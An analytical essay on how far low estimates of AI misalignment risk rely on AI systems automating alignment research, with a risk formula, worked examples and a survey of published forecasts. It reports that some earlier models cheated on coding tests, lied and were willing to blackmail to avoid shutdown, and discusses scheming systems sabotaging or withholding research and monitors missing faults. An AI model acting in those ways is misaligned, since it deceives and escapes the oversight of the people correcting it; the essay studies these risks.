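# How much low estimates of AI misalignment risk depend on automating alignment research

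## Misalignment estimates and the plan to let AI do alignment research

Misalignment risk is the danger that AI systems cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals their developers did not intend. Most writers have in mind a takeover, in which AI systems gain control that humans cannot win back. Alignment research is the effort to prevent such a catastrophe by making AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend, and by finding ways to check that they do.

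A misalignment risk estimate is a stated probability that misaligned AI will cause a catastrophe. These estimates vary widely, and many forecasters who give fairly low ones expect AI systems to do much of the alignment research.

### What a risk estimate claims

A forecaster's estimate is for a particular event, within a period, under certain conditions. People who quote the estimate often leave out one or two of these, so two estimates that seem to disagree may be about different things.

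Estimates of misalignment risk can refer to different events. *Introducing Superalignment* (OpenAI, 2023) warned that superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans) could lead to the disempowerment of humanity or even its extinction. Humans could lose power over their future and still survive, so a forecaster's figure for extinction should be no higher than their figure for disempowerment. Misuse also makes the event harder to define. A criminal might instruct an AI system to do damage, and the system might then go well past what the criminal wanted. Forecasters will differ on whether such a case counts as misalignment. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects the boundary between misuse and autonomous misbehaviour to blur as AI systems act more on their own (*An Alien Mind*, 2026).

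The period an estimate covers matters as much. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote in September 2026 of a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Two months later the blogger Zvi reported in *AI #194* that Christiano now saw a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months". Zvi counted this among the large updates people made after a report on how much AI was speeding up AI research. But the later wording also gives a definite period and describes a different event, since humans can lose control of AI systems without those systems taking over the world. Neither "meaningful" nor "material" is a number, so the two phrases don't show how far Christiano's opinion moved.

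Differences in the conditions attached to forecasts can obscure agreement as well as disagreement. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance of an AI takeover by 2040 if someone builds superintelligence by then, and another gives an unconditional 5% chance of a takeover by 2040. Suppose the second forecaster also thinks that superintelligence has a 50% chance of arriving by 2040 and that nothing short of it could take over. Then the second forecaster's estimate also implies a 10% chance of takeover if superintelligence is built by 2040, so the two agree.

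Other conditions concern what people choose to do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of dice with some fixed chance of disaster. He writes that people can make the risks "very small" with the right choices, but he gives no probability that people will make those choices. Eli Lifland (2026), a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, replied in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that very small risk would require many years of slowdown.

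Estimates of misalignment risk also depend on how much alignment research gets done before the dangerous systems arrive, and on who or what does it, though these assumptions are easy to leave unstated.

### What alignment researchers do

In its job posting *Researcher, Alignment Science*, OpenAI looks for people to study how to train models to understand what users ask for, act on it within safety constraints, verify what they did and report their limitations honestly. Much of the daily work is experimental.

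One task is to watch a model while it trains. Current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. During reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which developers reward a model for good results, a monitoring system reads that text for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI uses such monitors on its largest training runs, according to another of its job advertisements, and its researchers use what they catch to improve the rewards and the training environments. They do not train the model directly against the monitor because, according to Pachocki, a model has no direct incentive to keep bad intentions out of its reasoning as long as developers reward only the outcome.

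Researchers also deliberately train models to misbehave in known ways, then test their detection methods on those models. If a method misses a planted fault, researchers have little reason to trust it to find faults that arise unintentionally.

Grading is another problem. Developers have long trained assistants on human feedback, rewarding answers that people rate highly, but this stops working once people can no longer tell a good answer from a bad one. So researchers are testing ways for one AI system to help a person judge the work of another, an approach called scalable oversight.

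To take over alignment research, AI systems would have to choose questions, design experiments, build and run them, interpret the results and decide what to do next, as well as write code. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's systems had reached the level of a "research intern", meaning they carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the systems produced, and more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI made these measurements itself, and they cover all of its research, including both alignment and capabilities.

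Automated alignment research means alignment research in which AI systems do most of the work that human researchers do now.

### The plan, step by step

OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that it had no solution for steering or controlling a superintelligent system. The plan to let AI do alignment research is a way around this problem and can be outlined in four steps.

In this plan, a developer first builds an AI system that does alignment research about as well as the best human experts and that people can trust with the job. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls such a system an alignment MVP, after the "minimum viable product" that a start-up releases before the finished one. It need not be smarter than its makers. In OpenAI's 2023 version of the plan, the developer trains the system with help from other AI systems where its work is too hard for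 humans to grade, searches its behaviour and internals for problems, and tests the whole procedure on deliberately misaligned models.

Next the developer runs the system on a very large scale and sets it to work on aligning a more capable successor. Human experts are slow and scarce, whereas a company can get more AI labour by buying more computing power. Carlsmith would start with research that experiments or formal proofs can check. The AI systems would use it to find better ways of checking research in general. People could then use those methods on conceptual questions, where there are no experiments to run and people must check answers mainly by thinking hard about them.

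The step then repeats. Once people have grounds to trust the successor, it helps them align the next system, so no one ever has to align a system vastly more capable than the AI helpers they already have. The process is somewhat like a proof by induction, and as in such a proof, one failed step can undermine all the later ones.

The last step is the handoff, when humans leave the development and alignment of later AI systems to AI systems. Carlsmith distinguishes this from the alignment MVP. People could continue to supervise research by systems well above human level, stepping in only when they found a problem. A developer can therefore follow much of the plan without a handoff, though Carlsmith notes that there may be a tradeoff between safety and competitiveness in deciding how much to involve humans.

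Carlsmith argues for automating alignment research because building an alignment MVP is at least no harder than building an aligned superintelligence. If humans could build the superintelligence on their own, they could build the MVP and use its help for the rest. The route through automation is therefore open wherever the humans-only route is, and it may also be open where humans alone would fail. He makes a stronger claim, which he grants is disputable, that the MVP is much easier to build. The plan could still fail in practice if a developer has an alignment MVP but too little time to use it.

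His other argument is about speed. AI systems good enough to help with alignment can also help build more capable AI. If machines do the capabilities work while the safety work still depends on humans, Carlsmith thinks disaster is likely unless the safety work needs little labour or developers hold back a lot.

The plan could go wrong if an AI system is scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden objective. Such a system could sabotage its research or withhold good research it was capable of doing, and the people relying on it might not notice.

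### From a blog post to company policy

The plan in this form goes back to Jan Leike, who became OpenAI's head of alignment. In March 2022 he published "A minimal viable product for alignment" on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. The post proposed building an AI system aligned well enough to speed up the research needed to align more capable ones. That December he added a post titled "Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach".

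In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to pursue this idea, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and its chief scientist at the time. It pledged the effort a fifth of the computing power it had secured and aimed to solve the core technical challenges in four years by building a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". The notes to AXRP's podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) summarise the plan as working out how to build a trustworthy human-level AI researcher, then using it to solve the rest of the problem.

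Leike told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that he thought the effort was pretty likely to work. One of his reasons was that many tasks, including alignment research, are easier to evaluate than to do, so people could get a lot of leverage by having AI do parts of the research. His optimism therefore rested partly on automation, but he had other reasons too, and he did not say how optimistic he would be without it.

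In 2023, OpenAI aimed to solve the core problem of alignment by mid-2027. In September 2026, it was aiming to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, about eight months after its original deadline for solving the problem. The automated researcher is now meant to advance deep learning as well as alignment. OpenAI says it is pursuing the project partly because it hopes automated research could help solve alignment, and points out that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated alignment researcher. But it also says that it does not yet know how to get safely all the way to full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors, and that it cannot assume alignment will keep pace.

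Pachocki goes further in admitting this dependence. Researchers have no satisfactory theory of how AI models generalise, meaning how they will act in situations unlike their training. He thinks researchers are unlikely to develop one soon, "at least without the help of more powerful AI". He ranks an automated AI researcher first among OpenAI's priorities. The company would use it to work on alignment in repeated rounds while looking for ways to keep humans involved as AI improves itself. He says the company has declined to make a special effort on its models' mathematics because self-improvement and automated alignment research seem more urgent.

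OpenAI is pursuing the early steps of the plan but now publicly promises to stop short of the last one, the handoff. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control. But the company has not yet shown how people would keep a real part in research that machines do faster and better.

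Anthropic's leadership talks more about time. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow the growth of capabilities so that risk prevention can keep up. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* lists the four things he wants the extra time for: operational excellence, alignment, interpretability (the study of what goes on inside models) and testing. In November he proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic adopted a small one on its own. According to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*, it will wait 14 days before using any new advanced model to help build its successors, though Amodei had recommended 60 to 90. He describes the limit as applying to the use of a frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. If so, a new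 model could spend the waiting period on alignment research, which is the head start the plan needs, though two weeks is short. Global News also reports a finding by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, so AI is already speeding up capabilities work.

Amodei says the risk of losing control depends on careful training, the ability to look inside a model, and developers who are willing or obliged to hold a model back. AI systems might do much of the work behind the first two, or little of it, so it would be a mistake to read his "very small" estimate as dependent on automating alignment research. Lifland, who is outside the AI companies, thinks they do intend to use AI to speed up safety research, but calls their plans "nebulous". Even taking those plans into account, he and his colleagues do not think anyone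 is just a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligent AI.

Carlsmith considers what hopes would remain without the plan to automate alignment research: the alignment problem may be easy enough to solve with a small amount of human labour, powerful AI may take long enough to arrive that humans can do more, governments may agree on a sustained global slowdown, or AI may help to produce whole brain emulations, working copies of human brains on computers, which could do the research at machine speed. He thinks it unwise to bank on any of these. A forecaster who agrees with him and still gives a low risk estimate must be relying heavily on automation, while one who expects the problem to be easy may hardly be relying on it. The two differ in their risk without automation, the probability each would give if AI systems did no large share of alignment research.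 The further this probability is above a forecaster's actual estimate, the more that estimate depends on the plan.

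## Where automation enters the calculation of risk

A forecaster who expects AI systems to do alignment research needs two risk figures, one for the case where the automated research works and one for the case where it fails. The overall estimate averages the two, giving each a weight equal to its probability:

R = a·r_s + (1 − a)·r_f

R is the estimated misalignment risk, a is the chance that automated alignment research works, r_s is the risk if it works, and r_f is the risk if developers try it and it fails. "Works" here means that AI systems do most of the alignment research, and that developers get correct methods from it and use them on the systems that could cause a catastrophe. A looser definition would raise both a and r_s.

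Suppose, for illustration, that a is 0.7, r_s is 0.05 and r_f is 0.40. The cases where automation works add 0.7 × 0.05, or 3.5 percentage points, and the cases where it fails add 0.3 × 0.40, or 12 points, so the estimate is 15.5%. Halving a to 0.35 and changing nothing else raises the estimate to about 28%.

Over three quarters of the original 15.5% estimate comes from the cases where automation fails. If successful automation removed the risk completely, the estimate would fall by only 3.5 percentage points, the same as if a, the probability that automation succeeds, rose from 0.7 to 0.8.

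*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, a post by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, gives a figure close to r_s. It estimates that after a handoff, AI systems that start out aligned and competent enough would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with about a month of lead time, though it puts a question mark after the number. That suggests an r_s below 10%. The remaining risk also includes dangers such as rival AI projects and terrorist misuse, so the part due to misalignment alone should be smaller. But the estimate applies only if the systems start out aligned and competent enough, and much of the doubt about the plan is about whether developers can achieve that.

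### The chain of conditions behind a

For automated alignment research to work, five things have to be true:

1. Models can speed up alignment research greatly before they can cause a catastrophe.
2. This usable window, plus any lead time the leading developer spends on slowing down, is long enough.
3. Developers assign enough AI labour to alignment.
4. The results are correct, or people catch the errors that matter.
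5. Developers adopt the results, even when that is expensive.

Carlsmith's essay supports the first condition. Carlsmith expects that any AI system capable of causing a loss of control could also do alignment research as well as top human experts, so someone will probably have had such a system for at least some time beforehand, though how long is left open. The third condition looks weaker. According to *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment*, companies will probably use human-level AI systems as they use their human researchers, most of whom work on capabilities. The leading company will still have a rival a few months behind it, so it will have the same reason to put alignment second.

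If each condition has a 90% chance of holding given that the earlier ones hold, all five hold with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The plan therefore has about a 41% chance of failing, even though each part is likely to succeed. Setting a to 0.59 raises the estimate in the example from 15.5% to about 19%.

This multiplication is wrong if the 90% figures are for each condition considered on its own, because the conditions are correlated. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI risk, describes this kind of error in *The multiple stage fallacy*, using the statistician Nate Silver's forecast of Donald Trump's path to the presidential nomination as an example. Yudkowsky thinks Silver probably judged the later stages by his initial beliefs about Trump, instead of imagining what he would believe after Trump won the early ones. Similarly, a developer that has already spent months of lead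 time and much of its computing power on alignment research is probably the sort that adopts the results, so the fifth condition is more likely once the second and third hold.

If a forecaster gives each of the five conditions a 90% chance on its own and knows nothing about how they are related, a could be anywhere from 50% to 90%. If the conditions always hold or fail together, a is 90%, and R in the example is 8.5%. If no two of them ever fail together, the five 10% chances of failure add up, so a is 50% and R is 22.5%.

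The difficulty of alignment is one likely cause of correlation. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, and each condition has a 99% chance of holding if alignment is easy and an 81% chance if it is hard. Each condition still has a 90% chance overall, but all five now hold about 65% of the time. Conditions can also be negatively correlated. If extra labour brings little progress in any kind of AI research, capabilities grow slowly and the window is longer, but alignment researchers get less done each month.

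Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, restates two other parts of the fallacy. People forget that there may be several ways to reach a stage, and they tend to give middling probabilities, so a long enough list of stages can make anything look unlikely. In the chain above, plentiful labour can make up for a short window, so it is better to judge the second and third conditions together. Harms also shows that splitting a question too finely can inflate a risk. Someone might give humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each year of the next century, simply because 99% feels reasonable for a year they know nothing about. That implies a 63% chance that it kills everyone by the end of the century.

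The fourth condition has to hold again for every generation of models. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that automated research could lead people to misleading conclusions about safety even if no AI system is scheming. They focus on the overall safety assessment, the combined judgement of how likely the next model is to be scheming. They add in a footnote that if that model will also do alignment research, the assessment must also cover whether people will be able to judge its research well enough to assess the model after it. If each assessment had an independent 95% chance of being right, five assessments would all be right only 77% of the time.

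Correlated errors weaken the combined evidence within an assessment. If five tests each have a 10% chance of missing a fault, all five miss it one time in 100,000 when their errors are independent, but one time in ten when they share the same blind spot. The paper warns that automated research could produce a very large body of evidence with correlations that are hard to spot.

### Risk after failure and risk without automation

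The term r_f is the risk after developers have tried to automate alignment research and failed. It is normally higher than r_0, the risk if AI systems never do a large share of that research. The two are easy to confuse because people lack the benefits of automated alignment research in both cases.

One reason is that failure to automate alignment research is evidence that alignment itself is hard. If Carlsmith is right that automation can succeed wherever humans alone could, humans alone would also have failed to solve a problem that automation can't solve even with plenty of time and labour.

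Suppose again that alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, and that without automation the risk would be 10% if it is easy and 50% if it is hard, so r_0 is 30%. Suppose also that automation fails in 15% of the easy cases and 45% of the hard ones. It then fails 30% of the time overall, as in the first example, and three quarters of the failures are hard cases. The risk after a failure, r_f, is three quarters of 50% plus one quarter of 10%, or 40%. The failed attempt does no damage in this example, so r_f is ten points higher than r_0 only because automation fails more often when alignment is hard.

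Failed attempts can also do damage. Carlsmith worries, for example, that the plan could make people complacent, give companies cover for dangerous capabilities work, or weaken people's understanding of AI systems as they delegate more. He thinks these risks are probably worth taking. But he also says that automated research that falls well short of solving the problem may still produce evidence of danger that could persuade people to slow down. A visible failure might therefore leave the world safer than if nobody had tried, in which case r_f would be below r_0.

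How much people learn from a failure also depends on its cause. If automated research fails because a company gave it too little computing power, they learn something about the company but very little about alignment.

The earlier calculation kept r_f at 40% when it halved a, which raised the estimate to about 28%. But r_f should also change, depending on why a is lower. Suppose automation has become half as likely to work in easy and hard cases alike, perhaps because developers plan to give it less labour. Failure is then more common and is weaker evidence that alignment is hard, so in the example r_f falls to about 32% and the overall estimate rises only to about 23%. If the forecaster instead lowers a because alignment now looks harder, r_f should go up, and 28% is too low.

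### The dependence share

The dependence share is the fraction of the risk without automation that a forecaster removes by expecting automation to work:

dependence share = (r_0 − R) / r_0

With r_0 at 30% and R at 15.5%, the share is 14.5 / 30, or about 48%, so the plan removes nearly half of the risk this forecaster would otherwise estimate. Using r_f in place of r_0 would give 61%, which overstates the dependence.

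The estimate alone gives no clue to the share. The three illustrative forecasters below all put misalignment risk at 15.5%.

| Forecaster | a | r_s | r_f | r_0 | R | Dependence share | R if a halves and r_f stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects an easy problem | 0.70 | 14% | 19% | 17% | 15.5% | 9% | 17% |
| First example | 0.70 | 5% | 40% | 30% | 15.5% | 48% | 28% |
| Expects a hard problem | 0.85 | 2% | 92% | 80% | 15.5% | 81% | 54% |

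These three forecasters would give the same risk estimate in a survey, but bad news about automated alignment research would affect them differently. The one who expects alignment to be easy would barely change their estimate, while the one who expects it to be hard would go from a fairly low risk to one above 50%.

The share is only as accurate as the figure for r_0, which applies to a world the forecaster does not expect and may never have thought about in detail. The description of that world is also ambiguous, because AI systems that do no large share of alignment research might still speed up capabilities research, or they might do little of either. To find out how much an estimate depends on automating alignment research, the forecaster should change only that and assume that AI systems still speed up capabilities research.

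### What the formula leaves out

The choice between those two worlds matters because automation can also raise the risk. Suppose the 30% in the first example is the risk if AI systems speed up capabilities research while humans do the alignment research, and suppose the risk would be 12% if AI systems did little of either. A forecaster can then believe that automating alignment research cuts the risk almost in half, from 30% to 15.5%, and also that automating AI research as a whole raises it from 12% to 15.5%. The dependence share measures only the reduction from automating alignment research.

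How serious this is depends on whether alignment research can keep up. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay argues that developers can ultimately check capabilities work against objective measures such as revenue, and can recover from mistakes, whereas people have to rely on their own fallible judgement to evaluate alignment. If so, capabilities research may be easier to automate, however much effort goes into alignment. Carlsmith is less worried that the alignment work itself will speed up capabilities, because he says developers already spend so much on capabilities that efforts motivated by safety would probably add relatively little.

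The formula also has only two outcomes, though automated research could partly succeed. Redwood describes a range between distrusting AI systems completely and handing everything over to them. Developers might trust the systems with some kinds of task while humans do the rest.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) models partial success in alignment research. It starts with a 50% risk from AI and assumes that each year of research removes about one percentage point, so solving the problem would take about 50 years. The linear decline is a guess. The model can be extended to automation by counting correct AI research in years of human progress, with no threshold at which automation succeeds. If AI systems did the equivalent of 20 years of alignment research, they would lower the risk by 20 points. If they also brought superintelligence forward by ten years, humans would lose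 ten years of their own research, and the net reduction would be ten points.

### Published decompositions

Several writers have broken their estimates into steps, but the ones described here have no separate term for automated alignment research.

Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) estimates the risk at about 5% by 2070. The report is the standard example of what *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* describes as a conjunctive model, in which a catastrophe happens only if all of its conditions hold, in this case six. Automated research would affect the estimate mainly through the condition that aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the conditions, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He notes that drawing the values at random narrows the range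 somewhat but misses some kinds of correlation.

Harms was replying to the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who multiplied the probabilities of five stages to get a 2.6% chance of catastrophe from misalignment. The stages were a 90% chance that superintelligent agents get built, 30% that ordinary training fails to align them, 30% that better alignment methods also fail, 40% that nobody shuts the systems down after a near miss, and 80% that they are able to defeat humanity. Automated research would belong in the third stage. Harms paraphrased that stage as methods invented by Harms and his peers, and Bentham's Bulldog accepted the wording. Read literally, this means that human researchers invent the methods, so the dependence share is zero. But if the better methods could come only from AI labour, the total without it would rise to 8.6%, for a share of 70%. The published numbers are compatible with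 any share between zero and 70%.

Bentham's Bulldog also pointed out that if five steps towards catastrophe each have a 90% chance, the chance of all five is only 59%. Multiplying the probabilities here lowers the risk estimate, whereas the same calculation for the five conditions above raises it, because those are conditions for the plan's success. A forecaster who divides only one side into many steps can get almost any answer.

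*My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, a 2026 post, works through eleven claims that would each block a catastrophe, one of which is that aligning superintelligence is a tractable problem. Together they give a 42.22% chance of catastrophe. The post then gives 60% of the weight to a forecast by a group of superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, whose median estimate for an AI catastrophe by 2050 was 0.88%. The post doesn't break down that forecast, so nobody can calculate a dependence share for the final number, even with a complete account of the author's own reasoning.

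Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist at Redwood, estimates takeover risk according to how hard people try to prevent it. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), his estimates range from 7% under the most ambitious plan to 75% if almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. Each estimate already combines the cases where automated research works with the cases where it doesn't, so the gap between 7% and 75% reflects dependence on effort of every kind, including political effort to slow down.

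*Dynamical models of AI governability*, a paper from the research group EleutherAI, presents a mathematical model of whether human oversight can keep up with AI. The group knew of no earlier quantitative treatment of this question, and the paper cites Carlsmith's essay on automating alignment research as related work.

Figures for r_0 itself are also scarce. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports one that comes close, from David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. He puts the risk of human extinction from AI at 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. That assumption is more pessimistic than the one behind r_0, which is that human researchers continue their work. Dalrymple's r_0 for extinction should therefore be no higher than 5–8%, which leaves little risk for automation to remove.

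## Published low estimates sorted by their reliance on automation

Dalrymple's estimate of 5–8% is unusual because he states what it assumes about alignment research. Most forecasters publish a total and a few reasons. To judge how much their totals depend on automating alignment research, a reader has to check whether they list AI labour as a reason, whether their other reasons would support a similar figure, and whether they give a separate figure conditional on automated research failing.

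Some forecasters' low estimates depend mainly on automating alignment research, others depend on it partly, and the rest don't depend on it at all. Sorting the estimates requires interpreting what the forecasters wrote, and several estimates date from 2023 or earlier, so those forecasters may have changed their views since.

### Estimates that automation carries

Leike, who has since moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, is open about how much he relies on automation. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), he writes that he is more optimistic about alignment than ever.

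Part of his evidence would stand even if AI systems did no alignment research. Early in 2025 he was nervous about models that had gone through a lot of reinforcement learning. Some cheated on coding tests, some lied, and most were willing to blackmail people to prevent a shutdown. Anthropic's later models behaved much better on what he considers its best measure of alignment, in which one AI system tries to draw the model into misbehaving and another judges the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, did much better than the models Anthropic had released that May, and Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, did better still. A modest amount of extra training material almost eliminated the kind of misbehaviour that includes blackmail. This evidence still depends on some AI labour, because AI systems run these audits, but that is a much smaller job than doing the research.

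Leike describes all this as alignment "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what the models produce. He expects that a lot of current methods will no longer work in the same way once models are too capable for people to follow what they do on many tasks. He calls this the hard problem of alignment and says it remains unsolved. His answer is the alignment MVP, a model that human researchers trust more than themselves to do the research well. If they can build one, they don't have to solve the hard problem themselves.

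Without automation, Leike would still have reasons for optimism about models that people can supervise, but he would lose his plan for aligning superintelligence. He allows that if AI systems lack good judgement about which research is worth doing, they could still do the engineering, or try a great many ideas and leave people to pick out the promising results. But these fallbacks also need a lot of AI labour. He gives no probability of catastrophe, so there is no estimate to adjust if the plan fails.

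In his 2025 essay on automating alignment research, Carlsmith says he used to judge the difficulty of alignment by how hard it would be for humans to solve alone, which he now calls the wrong question. He explains why in *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, from a talk he gave at Anthropic the same year. He compares a developer's capability frontier (the most powerful system it has built) with its safety range (the level of capability it knows how to make safe). To solve alignment, the developer has to keep the frontier within the safety range all the way to superintelligence. Humans working alone probably could not extend the range as fast as AI labour pushes out the frontier.

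Carlsmith thinks that if developers can slow down only a little, whether they can safely automate alignment research is "central to our overall prospects". His hopes for that case therefore depend mostly on automation.

The figure people usually quote for Carlsmith is older than the argument for automating alignment research, so nobody can work out how much the figure depends on that argument. His report on power-seeking AI put the risk at about 5% by 2070, and in May 2022 he raised this to more than 10%. The later figure is only a lower bound, and a commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* warned that readers who don't learn a researcher's actual estimate anchor on the lowest number in the range.

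### Estimates that automation helps

Christiano's best-known figures date from 2023. According to *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model*, he put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%, of which 15 points were for takeovers by systems that humans build. The remaining seven points must be for takeovers by systems that other AI systems build. AI systems would presumably be doing much of the alignment research by that stage, so a failure of automation would do the most damage then.

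The split doesn't show how much Christiano was counting on automation. The seven points are the risk he expected to remain after any help from AI systems. Without that help, he might have put the same risk at ten points or at forty. AI help could also have lowered the 15 points, if he expected it to arrive before humans built their last systems. He now sees a material risk of takeover within a year, so the 22% is best treated as an old estimate.

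In 2023, Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research, published a talk on how developers might align very powerful AI if it arrived soon. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 10–20% if companies deploy transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world drastically, within ten years and after following the kind of plan he described. He thought developers would probably do something riskier. He also called the risk unacceptable and regretted having sounded too relaxed about it in the talk.

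The plan uses AI labour at two points. During training, AI systems help people judge the model's work. After deployment, a company could use its AI systems for alignment research. Shlegeris separates this research from the routine work of checking AI outputs for anything suspicious, which he would also give to AI. He lists other uses, including tightening computer security and helping governments enforce limits on dangerous training. Some of these would still help if automated research failed.

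Shlegeris also names two changes that he thinks could bring the overall chance of takeover down to about 1%. One is spreading the automation of research and development over a decade instead of a year. The other is having much better arguments that a system is safe, for example from studying its internals. Automated researchers might help produce those arguments, but he doesn't say they must. His text therefore supports rating his estimate's reliance on automated alignment research as moderate, but not putting a number on it.

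Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, wrote in 2023 that there was a "nontrivial" chance of avoiding AI takeover even if concern about AI risk barely grew and researchers made no surprising breakthroughs. He thought aligning the first roughly human-level systems might be easy or might be fiendishly hard. If that went well, those systems could do a great deal of alignment research, even if much more capable ones arrived only months later.

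Karnofsky was also optimistic because he expected some benefit from safety standards with outside monitoring, from a careful company near the front of the race, and from security good enough to stop the theft of a powerful model. He thought that even if automated alignment research proved impossible, a company with a lead of several months could use its AI systems to produce convincing demonstrations of the danger. He gave no probability of takeover. He disclosed that his wife is the president of Anthropic and owns a large stake in it, which is relevant to his recommendation to back a careful AI company.

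Amodei's estimate of a "very small" risk, which holds only if people make the right choices, is harder to place. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has led grantmaking on AI safety, told 80,000 Hours that the public safety plans of Amodei's company, Anthropic, and of OpenAI and Google DeepMind all involve using AI more for safety work as it improves. But Amodei also counts on people being willing to hold back a dangerous model, which automated research can't ensure, so he probably belongs among the forecasters whom automation helps.

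The role of AI labour is clearer in the 2.6% estimate by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog. He gives better alignment methods a 70% chance of working if ordinary training fails, partly because he expects AI systems to help with the research for years. He also thinks researchers can run the same model through the same situation many times, set traps to see whether it misbehaves, read its chain of thought, and perhaps build a lie detector for it. People could do much of this without automating the research.

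If better methods had a 50% chance of working without AI labour, removing that labour would raise his total from 2.6% to 4.3%, for a dependence share of 40%. The 50% is illustrative, since he gives no such figure. If the methods depended entirely on AI labour, removing it would raise the total to 8.6%.

### Estimates that do not need automation

In their 2023 essay "AI is easy to control", Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%, one of the lowest estimates. They call it "a tail risk worth considering" (quoted in Steven Byrnes's reply, *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*). They argue that developers have far more powerful ways of controlling AI systems than people have of controlling one another, and that it is also easier to research better ways of controlling AI than of controlling people. This argument would work just as well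 if humans did all the research.

Pope and Belrose's argument may not cover the most dangerous systems. In the comments on *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control”*, one participant quotes the worry that they may have in mind systems not much smarter than the smartest humans, when the real danger comes from much smarter ones. The participant says that Pope and Belrose don't seem to argue from the labour of human-level models, but that optimism about using those models well should justify a good deal of optimism generally. Automating alignment research could therefore extend their case to superintelligence.

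The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor treat AI as a normal technology and expect its effects to take decades to spread through the economy. They expect that people can keep control of it without a breakthrough in alignment. They give no probability of existential catastrophe because they distrust such estimates.

Cotra told 80,000 Hours that how much people expect AI to speed up science and industry correlates very strongly with how likely they think it is to go badly. In her experience, reasonable people who want AI to move faster usually expect society to take 50 or 100 years to get the benefits, and would like to cut that to 35. People who worry about extinction expect an explosion that lasts a few years at most, and would like to stretch it to ten.

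Someone who expects decades of gradual change does not need AI to do alignment research, because humans will have time to do it. But this optimism assumes that AI will not greatly speed up AI development. METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help therefore counts against it, whether or not alignment research can be automated.

The lowest figures come from superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the institute's 2022 tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts estimated the danger from AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats. A smaller study from the same institute comes closer to showing whether the superforecasters' optimism about AI depends on alignment research.

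In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed experts about which future events would change their minds about AI risk, and turned the answers into forecasting questions. In 2023 they put some of these questions to eight superforecasters and to eleven experts who were worried about AI. On average, the superforecasters gave a 0.25% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the experts gave 16.8%. Both groups then estimated how likely extinction would be if particular events happened first.

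One of these events was that by 2070 nobody has built an artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI system with broad human-level abilities) that shows good signs of being aligned. If that happened, the experts' estimate of the chance of extinction would be about 1.5 times their usual figure, and the superforecasters' would be 0.8 times theirs. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took the absence of aligned AGI as a sign that nobody had built AGI of any kind.

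A better test is a scenario in which AI investment is high, experts agree that alignment is very difficult, and politicians pay too little attention to safety. The superforecasters' risk estimate rises by a factor of only 1.3, from 0.25% to about 0.33%, while the experts' rises by a factor of 4.2, which would take it to about 70%. Only five experts answered the question, so a single extreme answer could move their average considerably. The superforecasters reacted far more strongly to visible harm, and their estimate would rise 23-fold if AI systems killed over a million people and the world's response did not noticeably reduce the danger.

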